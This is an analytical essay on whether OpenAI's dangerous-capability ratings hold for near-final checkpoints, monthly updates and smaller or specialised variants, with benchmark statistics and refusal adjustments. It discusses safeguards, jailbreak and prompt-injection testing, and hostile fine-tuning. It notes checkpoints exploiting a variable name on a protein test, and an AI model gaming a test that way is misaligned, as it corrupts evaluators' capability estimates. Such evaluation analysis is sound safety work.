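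Medicine has the same problem in reverse, because drug companies often run trials to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior drug can become the comparison for the next trial, so that effectiveness declines from one generation to the next. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the limit on how much worse a new drug may be at least partly on the original drug's results against placebo. The equivalent for AI models is to compare every update with the last fully tested version.

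The small-change premise also assumes that a small change in training has a small effect. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) warn that engineers may be unable to predict how even slight changes in training data will affect a model. The usual response is to redo the entire safety case after retraining, which they consider disproportionate. They propose recording the assumptions behind a safety case, monitoring for signs that one has failed, and then having people work out which parts to redo. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices would need a monitor for children's voices. In a preparedness assessment, OpenAI could perhaps keep its tests and its account of how an attack would work, but it would need new scores if the weights had changed.

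A verdict on one version is easier to extend to another when there is a wide margin between what the tested model can do and what would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* suggests measuring this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can do only a beginner's exercise is far from being able to carry out a real attack by itself, and a modest update is unlikely to change that. But developers seldom disclose how wide a margin they leave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 25% for explaining how its assessments allow for later enhancements. That developer mentions a "safety buffer" but gives little detail on how it ensures the buffer is wide enough.

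### Proxy

Suppose a developer has tested its flagship model for cyberattack skills but has only general benchmark scores for a smaller model. It could estimate the smaller model's cyberattack skills from the gap between the two models' general scores. The models don't have to be similar for this to work, but general scores must be good predictors of cyberattack skills.

A model's score on one benchmark of ordinary skills is a fairly good predictor of its score on another. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on the same twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and one general factor accounted for about 75% of the variation the benchmarks shared. However, in the best-fitting statistical models, three factors predicted a missing score slightly better than one did.

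A correlation of 0.79 between general and cyber scores leaves substantial room for error in predicting one from the other. If the scores followed a normal distribution with that correlation, cyber scores among models with the same general score would still have 61% of the original standard deviation (√(1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.61). A model with a predicted cyber score half an original standard deviation below the threshold would have about a one in five chance of being above it, which is too high if the threshold marks the ability to cause mass harm.

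The premise may be even weaker within one model family. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes benchmarks agree, but that trend doesn't help compare two models in that family released on the same day.

A model's coding ability can also be a misleading guide to its hacking ability. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned for software engineering. It did worse on every security benchmark than the general-purpose model it came from.

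### When one premise rests on another

Applying a verdict to another version may take several steps: the final model is close to the tested checkpoint, the small variant is weaker than the final model, and a new harness adds little to the small variant. Reynolds shows that each step can be sound while the whole argument fails, because a later step may depend on an unstated assumption that the earlier ones didn't establish.

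How much a chain of inferences weakens depends on the premise. Inferences from dominance don't weaken, provided that every comparison concerns the same category and the same kind of attacker, because if C(u₂) ≤ C(u₁) and C(u₁) ≤ C(u₀), then C(u₂) ≤ C(u₀). If the premise is that each change is small, the possible gains add up, as in the example of the three updates. Inferences from proxies can weaken quickly. If A correlates with B at 0.8, and B with C at 0.8, the correlation between A and C could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.

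Another option, which Reynolds calls replacement, is to skip the chain and test the unit in question directly. If the developer already has the model, testing it is often simpler than defending three premises about it.

### The verdict on safeguards

OpenAI judges safeguards separately, roughly by how much a hostile user can still get out of the model with them on. Suppose a model's capability is 57 without safeguards and 30 with them, and an update raises the second figure to 50 but leaves the first unchanged. The capability verdict still holds for the updated model, but the verdict on safeguards does not.

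*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model for one narrow task may unintentionally change what it refuses elsewhere. Any further training therefore puts trained refusals at risk. A separate classifier isn't affected in the same way, but a developer would still have to check that it catches the new model's dangerous answers as reliably as the old one's.

Applying a verdict on u₀'s safeguards to u₁ therefore assumes that the safeguards work at least as well on u₁ and that whatever still gets through is no more dangerous. A more capable model can fail this test even if it refuses as often, because each answer that gets through may be more useful to an attacker. Showing that u₁ is no more capable than u₀ isn't enough either, since a weaker model may also be easier to persuade to give harmful answers.

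A mistake about capability can also undermine the judgement about safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that a model that complies with dangerous requests may still be safe to release if it lacks the ability to help. If its developer then mistakenly applies the "below" verdict to a stronger successor, the successor's only protection is the same weak refusals that did no harm in the earlier model.

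*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing an update in the configuration the developer will deploy, including its memory and tool rules, and not relying on the scores used to select it. If a team picks the best of twenty candidates on a refusal test, part of the winner's score is probably luck, and a new test is likely to find harmful answers more often.

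## Does a test of a near-final checkpoint hold for the launched model and its later updates?

A near-final checkpoint's rating applies most safely to the launched model when the checkpoint scored far from the threshold. OpenAI has mostly argued instead that little changed between the checkpoint and the launch. Outsiders can't check this, and in the best-documented case, the o1 model of December 2024, the late changes were of a kind that could raise scores on tests of dangerous capability. The problem continues after launch, because OpenAI sometimes updates a model monthly and several of its tests are too small to detect a modest gain.

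### The two o1 checkpoints

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024. Under the beta framework, it rated the model Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Medium was the highest rating allowed for release, so o1 would have been over the limit if either Medium rating should have been one level higher.

In the first version of the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI gave a general warning that production scores "may vary slightly" from those of the tested model because of system updates, final parameters, the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and other factors. A later version of the card (OpenAI, 2024) kept this warning and added that the results came from two checkpoints, one nearly final and the other released on December 5.

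The preparedness tests and the external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, used the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI used the release version to test refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), factual errors, bias, the model's chain of thought and its performance in other languages. The American and British government AI safety institutes also tested "a version of the o1 model", but OpenAI did not specify which.

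OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later changes were incremental post-training improvements. Those changes had made o1 better at following instructions and formatting requirements. An unchanged base model proves little by itself, so the argument depends on the late post-training having had little effect in the areas that OpenAI rated. OpenAI published no direct measurement of that effect. It had run every preparedness test on the near-final checkpoint, so there were no scores from the later one to compare.

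### How much did o1 change?

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had tested one model and published the results under another's name. The results had already puzzled people because o1 did worse than o1-preview, the version it replaced, on a number of OpenAI's own benchmarks.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote online that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". If he is right, the late changes may have been larger than the card's word "incremental" suggests. For example, if the near-final checkpoint scored 10 points below the preview on some test, and the released model would have beaten the preview, then the late changes added more than 10 points on that test. The remark was informal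 and roon gave no scores, but it came from inside the company.

He also suggested that the preparedness tests are meant more to certify that models are not dangerous than to measure exactly how capable they are. That is a fair defence if the checkpoint was far below the threshold, because a rough measurement is enough in that case. But it does little to justify testing a weaker model, since even a test of the right model gives only a lower bound on its capability, as Mowshowitz pointed out.

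METR's tests of o1 also give a specific reason to expect better instruction following to raise scores. On tasks that an agent has to carry out with tools, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours per task, but METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious. In some of them, for example, the model could have gone further but used its tools incorrectly. Suppose an agent completes 40 out of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. If better instruction following turns a quarter of those 42 into successes, the agent completes about 50 tasks without having learned anything new about hacking or biology.

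Mowshowitz got some details wrong, partly because OpenAI had explained so little. He believed that the refusal tests were also run on the earlier checkpoint, but according to the later version of the card, they were run on the released model. The refusal scores are identical in both versions, so OpenAI seems to have clarified which model it tested without rerunning the tests. He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1. METR's results appear in the card's section on external red teaming, which would mean that it tested the near-final checkpoint. The released model may therefore have been a better agent than those results suggest.

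He expected milder consequences than his title suggests. He would not have been surprised if o1 belonged at Medium in more areas than OpenAI said, but he would have been surprised if it was High in any. Only a High rating would have blocked the release. OpenAI's later assessment gives him some support. In April 2025, under revised thresholds, it still believed that its most advanced models could not pose severe risks. The decision to release o1 was therefore probably right, but the two Low ratings are doubtful. Users of o1 pro, which used more computation on each answer, had even less evidence about its risks.

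### More time or a later checkpoint

OpenAI handled its next reasoning model, o3-mini, better. The o3-mini card, published on January 31, 2025, less than two months after o1, also named a near-final checkpoint and a launched one, and OpenAI again argued that the base model was the same and the late changes were small. But it used the near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran all the other tests on the launched model. The exceptions make sense, since a company can rerun an automated test quickly but has to recruit people again for a persuasion study.

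On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. Staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to test some models, down from several months, and some testers of the forthcoming o3 were getting less than a week. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported a broader version of the complaint about o1, that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the final models. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models, and that it had become more efficient by automating tests.

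If the launch date is fixed, addressing one of the two complaints makes the other worse, because a longer test has to begin earlier, on a checkpoint further from the finished model. This affects outside testers most. SecureBio, for example, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its launch and updated configurations 11 days before. Testers can get both a long test and a final model only if the developer finishes the model and then delays the launch. A compromise with a shorter delay is to run the slow tests on a good checkpoint, then repeat the quick ones on the final model to see whether the results have changed. OpenAI did roughly this with o3-mini.

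OpenAI could support the claim that the two versions were "basically identical" with a table of scores from both, but its reply to the newspaper didn't include one. It was reasonable to want that table after what roon had written about o1. When o3 came out on April 16, OpenAI's card compared helpful-only versions with "launch candidates", which had their safety training and were close to what OpenAI was about to release. That label is more informative than a model name alone, although a candidate can still change before launch.

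### July's GPT-5.6 Sol and August's

A model can change much more after launch than in its last weeks of training. One example is the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same name as the July version still in use elsewhere. OpenAI gave both versions the same ratings: High in biology and chemistry, High in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. For the August version, OpenAI used a different kind of evidence in each category.

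In biology it tested the new version directly. OpenAI published these scores for both:

| Test | July | August | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out the one protein in five that binds to a target, with four attempts | 7.6% | 5.27% | 30% (Critical) |
| Designing DNA that binds strongly to given proteins, compared with a free design program | 13.7% | 12.55% | 90% (Critical) |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will package DNA | 0.529 | Not run | 0.600 (Critical) |
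| Safe responses to prompts about severe biological misuse | 0.943 | 0.954 | None |
| Safe responses to dual-use biology prompts | 0.911 | 0.945 | None |
| Safe responses to cyber prompts from real use | 0.981 | 0.999 | None |
| Safe responses to synthetic cyber prompts | 0.998 | 0.982 | None |

The August version did slightly worse on both Critical tests it took and was a little safer on three of the four refusal tests. Nothing here suggests the update made the model more dangerous. On the protein and DNA tests, both versions are so far below the threshold that the difference between them doesn't matter.

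The virus-shell test is less reassuring. OpenAI decides by majority, so it skipped this test for August because two of the three results were already below their thresholds. A third result could not have changed the majority, but July's model had come closest to the threshold on this test, reaching 88% of it, compared with 25% on the protein test and 15% on the DNA test. Version 2 requires an overall judgement, and for that a score of 0.61 would have been worth knowing, even with the other two scores low.

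In cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints and treated them as representative of the launched models, saying it had added no "net-new training designed to advance cyber capabilities" between the checkpoints and the launch. This is a better argument than the one for o1, because it concerns cyber capabilities specifically and not just the base model. But training designed for another purpose can still improve those capabilities. OpenAI did not improve o1's instruction following to make it better at hacking, for example, but an agent that makes fewer mistakes with its tools will get further into a network.

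The difference between the tested checkpoint and the launched model hardly matters for the High rating. Sol's checkpoint solved 97% of a set of hacking puzzles and beat the High threshold on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications. If the launched model was a little better, it would still be rated High. Luna's checkpoint fell below the threshold on CVE-Bench, but OpenAI treated Luna as High too, so if that rating was wrong, it would at worst mean unnecessary safeguards.

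The verdict that Sol was below Critical needs more support. OpenAI lists one test for Critical in cybersecurity, which measures whether a model can find flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them, but it gives no August score for that test. It concluded that the August models were below Critical because their measured capabilities were similar to those of July's models, which were also below Critical. The verdict on the launched model therefore depends on two inferences, one from July's models to the August checkpoint and one from that checkpoint to the launched model. Each looks reasonable, but capability could have increased both times, and OpenAI published no estimate of how large a total increase would reach Critical.

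OpenAI ran no tests of AI self-improvement on Sol. It inferred that Sol was below High because the July release was below High and Sol performed much like it on several general tests of intelligence. This is the proxy premise from the previous section, and it is strongest here because the two versions are closely related and their general scores are nearly the same. Even so, OpenAI ran new tests for the two categories it rated at or above High but none for the one it rated below, where a mistake is more dangerous. Skipping the tests becomes harder to justify as more of OpenAI's models approach the threshold that GPT-6.2 Astra reached in November.

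### Updates that keep the old name

The August models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ordinary chats. OpenAI had updated that model in May and June without renaming it. The August card gives separate safety scores for the original and both updates, which show how much a monthly update can change a model's behaviour. On difficult prompts about gore, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's policy rose from 60.4% to 79.7% in May and 82.7% in June. On sexual content, it rose from 83.6% to 98.9% in May, then fell to 97.0% in June. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, it rose from 83.9% to 85.2% in May and 96.7% in June.

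OpenAI tested both updates on disallowed content, content for users under 18, images, and conversations about mental health. The card reports a result for May but not June on attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. Its tables of biology and cybersecurity scores include no version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The framework's rule on incremental updates allows these omissions, which are probably a sensible way to save testers' time on a fast chat model well behind the flagship. But an update can be incremental in the amount of training and still have a large effect on safety scores. The share of gore responses that broke the policy fell by nearly half in one month.

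Updates also affect comparisons between system cards. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. This helps readers compare a new model with the one in use today, but it makes slow growth in capability harder to detect, because the baseline changes with every update.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna first appeared in ChatGPT Work and Codex in September (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better, and far more affordable*). On October 7, OpenAI published a card for updated versions of both, which Bao Yilong (2026) summarised in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Paying ChatGPT users got the new Sol, and people on the free and Go plans got the new Luna. OpenAI rated both updated models High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity,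 and below High in self-improvement, the same ratings it had given the GPT-5.6 models.

OpenAI published new cybersecurity scores with the October update. According to Bao, Sol scored 82.62% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into increasingly powerful attacks, and 68.85% on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether it can discover such flaws from limited information. Luna scored 44.66% and 48.50%. In August, OpenAI had classed both tests as informational, meaning that neither has a threshold for High or Critical, so the scores can be used to follow progress but not to determine whether a model reaches either level.

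The refusal scores show that OpenAI's baseline was August's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that October's GPT-6 Sol replaced in ordinary chats. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 on severe biological prompts and 0.971 on dual-use prompts. Bao gives the earlier figures as 0.954 and 0.945, which exactly match GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. ChatGPT users can see from this comparison what changed on October 7, but applying a verdict on September's GPT-6 Sol to October's, or the reverse, would require a comparison of those two versions, which these scores don't provide.

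OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum, dated October 29, for another update to GPT-6 Luna. That makes three versions in about five weeks. At that pace, an outside group that needs three weeks for an assessment would often be reporting on a version that OpenAI had already updated.

### How small a change can a test detect?

When OpenAI reports that two versions score about the same, the value of the comparison depends on how large a difference the test could have revealed. Every test uses a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, then

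standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. Its indicative threshold is 80%. The standard error of a score near 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2/60) ≈ 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. The same formula gives the following figures for some of OpenAI's other tests.

| Test | Questions or tasks | Value of one | Standard error |
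|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging (self-improvement) | 41 | 2.4 points | 7.8 points at a score of 50% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 1.7 points | 5.2 points at 80% |
| Troubleshooting published lab protocols | 108 | 0.9 points | 4.8 points at 44% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 0.6 points | 3.9 points at 36% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 0.3 points | 2.5 points at 31% |
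| DNA design | 550 | 0.2 points | 1.4 points at 13% |

Some of these error estimates are too low, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. The 156 questions on unpublished protocols cover only 52 protocols, with three questions on each. If a model that understands a protocol tends to get all three right, the test is closer to one with 52 questions, and the standard error could be as high as 6.7 points. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set this test's threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends on one or two people near the top.

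The DNA test score fell from 13.7% in July to 12.55% in August, a change well within the noise. Both scores are more than 75 points below the threshold, so no plausible error could bring either up to it.

On the tacit knowledge test, August's GPT-5.6 Luna had the higher score of the two new models, 82.97%, with OpenAI counting every refusal as a success so as not to underestimate it. That is less than two questions above the threshold. An interval of two standard errors either way runs from about 73% to 93%, so a different set of 60 similar questions could easily have put Luna below the threshold. Averaging many runs of the same questions would remove the variation between runs, but the result would still depend on which 60 questions the test contains. The rating didn't depend on this result, because Luna also passed two other tests and OpenAI was already treating the family as High.

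Comparing two versions on the same questions is more precise than comparing scores from different tests, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two versions disagree on ten of the 60 questions, and the newer one is right on eight of those, so its score is 10 percentage points higher. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the evaluators would report no significant difference.

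In its safety tables, OpenAI calls two results "comparable" when the difference between them is not statistically significant. For example, it rated August's GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts about extremism, although the share of responses that broke the policy rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. That rise may well be chance, but readers can't tell from the table whether it is chance or a real increase of about two-thirds.

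To reach a capability verdict, evaluators need to know how large a gain the test can rule out. Suppose the ten disagreements on the 60-question test now split evenly, five in favor of each version, so that the two scores are equal. The standard error of the difference is √10/60, or about 5.3 points, so the evaluators can be 95% confident only that the newer version has gained less than about 9 points. If the older version was 5 points below the threshold, an unchanged score is not enough to show that the newer one is also below it. At the same rate of disagreement, ruling out a 5-point gain would take about 180 questions, three times as many.

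## Do smaller and specialised variants share the flagship's rating?

Models in one family often have the same ratings, but not always. OpenAI has rated most of its smaller and specialised models individually, and since September 2026 some of those ratings have differed from the flagship's. The differences follow no fixed pattern. GPT-6 Sol was rated one level below its flagship in cybersecurity, while GPT-6.2 Sol matched its flagship in cybersecurity but was rated lower in self-improvement. The ratings are least certain where OpenAI compared a small model with a larger one instead of testing it.

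### From o1-mini to GPT-5.6

In September 2024, OpenAI covered o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in one system card and gave them identical ratings. o1 received the same ratings that December. In April 2025, OpenAI also covered o3 and o4-mini in one card and concluded that neither reached High in any Tracked Category.

A small model released between those two pairs, o3-mini, did get a higher rating than the larger o1. In January 2025, it became the first OpenAI model rated Medium for model autonomy, eight weeks after OpenAI had rated o1 Low. OpenAI attributed this to better coding and research engineering. Because o3-mini was newer than o1 as well as smaller, the case is weak evidence about siblings trained at the same time, but it shows that a "mini" label is a poor guide to ratings across generations.

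By July 2026, the smaller models were capable enough to need serious safeguards of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol, Terra and Luna High in biology and cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI still adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. It gave Sol and Terra a new kind of classifier that monitors a model's internal activity and can stop a dangerous answer partway through. It also singled out Sol and Terra as able to find software flaws and pieces of exploits, though neither could carry out a full attack on a hardened target by itself.

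Sharing a rating is weak evidence that two models are similarly capable. The High rating covers everything from the High threshold up to the Critical threshold, and two models can be far apart within that range.

### The GPT-6 family splits

OpenAI rated the GPT-6 flagship Critical and the family's smaller models High, the first such split since version 2 of the framework.

| Model | Card or appendix | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
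|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 9 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | High | Critical | Below High |

The GPT-6 models differ most clearly on a test of writing working exploits for software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reported success rates of 31.5% for Astra, 5.5% for Sol and 0% for Luna. The flaws were recent, so they were unlikely to be in the training data. On ExploitBench, which uses older flaws, Sol scored 81.7% and Luna 43.4%, but OpenAI believes that exposure to those flaws in training may have inflated the results.

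Older kinds of test alone might not have shown how far apart the models were. Astra succeeded nearly six times as often as Sol on the recent flaws, but the gap was smaller on SEC-Bench Pro, the test of finding browser flaws, where Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 66.3%.

Sandbox Bench gave a similar result with only 22 targets: five runtimes (software that executes programs), 14 parsers (software that reads data) and three proxies that control outgoing traffic. Astra beat ten of them, including at least one of each type. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each beat one, a runtime. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few targets. If the target that GPT-6 Sol beat was among Astra's ten, there were nine targets that only one of the two models beat, and Astra beat all nine. If the two models were equally good, one of them would win all nine about once in 256 comparisons.

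Outside evidence also points to a gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier cyber ranges and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This supports a real difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it extends to GPT-6 Sol only if that model is no better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

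OpenAI's scores suggest that GPT-6 Sol is no more capable at cybersecurity than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher maximum score on SEC-Bench Pro (79.1% to 66.3%) and on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified flaws (30.3% to 22.1%). It used substantially more output to reach those scores, and GPT-6 Sol did better on ExploitGym at similar output lengths, but the maximum is more relevant to a capability rating. The Safety Advisory Group judged the evidence sufficient to recommend a rating below Critical for both smaller models, and OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

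OpenAI also ran self-improvement tests on the smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Both scored slightly below their predecessors at debugging research code. Sol also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips, while Luna did about as well as the previous Luna. These results make a rating below High easier to accept than general intelligence scores alone would.

### Critical models get cheaper

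About eight weeks after the first Critical designation, GPT-6.1 Terra became the first of OpenAI's less expensive models to need Critical safeguards in cybersecurity. OpenAI documented the model on October 26 in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the model's release to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in ChatGPT Work and Codex.

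Terra's price does not indicate that rating. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, it costs developers half as much as either GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. At medium reasoning effort, it matches GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional computer work, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. This result shows that a cheaper model can equal the flagship at some kinds of work, which is reason enough to test it separately in each Tracked Category. The result is not evidence of hacking ability, since the tasks include work such as building a 3D model from architectural drawings.

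OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in November, eight weeks after rating GPT-6 Sol only High. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol its most capable releases for cybersecurity tasks. Taken literally, this means that November's cheaper model is better at those tasks than September's flagship. A name such as "Sol" therefore shows a model's place in the current price list but is a poor guide to capability from one version to the next.

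The two GPT-6.2 models' ratings differ only in self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally with a High rating in that category, and Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this "rather than dodging". He also doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident about this.

### Why Luna skipped the Critical biology tests

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol for Critical capability in biology but did not test GPT-6 Luna. It said Luna needed no separate testing because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High capability. By this dominance premise, Luna must be below Critical because it is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below Critical.

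OpenAI showed that Luna was worse at questions about laboratory work and inferred that it was no better at biological design. But the High and Critical tests measure different skills. The High tests cover troubleshooting laboratory work. In most of the Critical tests, the model is given experimental data and software and has to predict how proteins or viruses will behave.

Astra and GPT-6 Sol took both sets of tests, so their results offer a check on that inference. These are the scores for High, in percent:

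| Test | Threshold | Astra, as answered | Astra, refusals counted as correct | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| Published lab protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 | 45.3 | 38.6 |

Astra leads Sol on all four if its refusals are counted as correct, but on only two without that adjustment. The adjustment matters because Astra refused far more of these questions than earlier models did, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong.

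OpenAI does not say whether the scores for Sol and Luna include this adjustment. There is weak evidence that Sol's do. The adjustment raises Astra's tacit knowledge score from 38 out of 60 to 54, which means Astra refused 16 questions. If Sol's 79.2% is unadjusted, Sol refused at most about 12, even though it was slightly stricter than Astra with dual-use prompts on OpenAI's separate refusal test. The evidence is weak because that test uses different prompts. If Sol's scores are unadjusted, it is fairer to compare them with Astra's unadjusted scores, and Sol is then ahead on published protocols and tacit knowledge.

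On the Critical tests Astra has no clear overall lead:

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra, helpful-only | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells will package DNA | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | Not given | 0.534 |
| How mutations affect a human protein, SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.273 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
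| How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 13.13 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

In its comparison, OpenAI used whichever of Astra's results came closest to the threshold. On that basis, GPT-6 Sol beat Astra on two tests, by 0.534 to 0.528 on virus shells and by 0.463 to 0.45 on coronaviruses. It also narrowly beat the ordinary version of Astra on viral evolution, though GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models, did best on that test.

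These small leads may be noise. The virus-shell score is a rank correlation over 1,100 sequences. With that many sequences, a correlation near 0.53 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, more than three times Sol's lead. The coronavirus data cover three viruses and 35 receptor proteins, at most 105 pairings, and the models had to predict only some of them. Astra's two versions differ by 0.03 on that test, about twice the gap between Sol and the better Astra version. The helpful-only Astra also did worse than the ordinary one on SHP2, although removing refusals should not make a model worse at predicting mutations.

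So although the results don't show that Sol is better than Astra at biological design, they do show that any lead Astra has in laboratory troubleshooting doesn't reliably carry over to design. Two tests that OpenAI is retiring support the same conclusion. Astra picked out the one working protein binder in 0.0% of cases, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was also slightly worse at designing DNA. OpenAI found that the protein test was flawed because some interim checkpoints had worked out from a software variable's name that only one of the five candidates was right.

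The verdict on Luna is still probably correct, for a better reason than the one OpenAI gave. The three models that took the virus-shell test scored within 0.006 of each other, and all were at least 0.066 below the threshold. To cross it, Luna would have to beat the best of them by more than ten times the difference between their highest and lowest scores. On the other three tests, every model was proportionally further from the threshold. Because the margins are so wide, this argument doesn't require Luna to be weaker than any other model.

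The missing label on the High scores is more worrying, because refusals could lower a capable model's scores enough for OpenAI to skip a test. GPT-6 Luna gave safe responses to 96.2% of dual-use biology prompts, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI compared Luna's unadjusted scores with adjusted ones for GPT-5.6 Sol, part of Luna's apparent weakness could come from refusals, which an attacker may be able to get around. The effect can be large enough that Astra's unadjusted score on tacit knowledge is below Luna's. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing both scores for Luna, as it did for Astra. Running the Critical tests would be more conclusive, but OpenAI might first have to make a helpful-only version of Luna.

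### Models trained for a speciality

A variant of any size may outperform its flagship in a dangerous category if it has had extra training in that category or a closely related area. OpenAI's coding models are the best-documented example.

In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for long coding jobs. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November and GPT-5.2-Codex in December. OpenAI described each of the later two as its strongest cybersecurity model yet, but placed both below High. It also reported that scores on its hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Some of that 49-point rise came from three months of general progress, so coding training can't explain all of it.

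In February 2026, the coding variant GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

It is less clear that coding training was the cause. The general flagship in February, GPT-5.2, was two months older than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the coding model may have been ahead mainly because it was newer. The cause hardly matters for a safety team, because if OpenAI had applied GPT-5.2's rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have released the model without the safeguards it decided were necessary.

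Specialised training can also have less effect than its purpose suggests. In Cyber-Zero's tests, a model fine-tuned for software engineering did worse at security than the model it came from. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make a dangerous version of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They used reinforcement learning to improve it at biological threat tasks with a web browser and at hacking puzzles in a coding environment. The results still fell short of o3, which was itself below High in both categories. A model that starts far enough below the High threshold can stay below it even after hostile fine-tuning.

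OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced the model of the same name on November 5 as one trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. The model is a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), and OpenAI initially offered it only to selected customers in a programme for vetted defenders. It wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same research harness.

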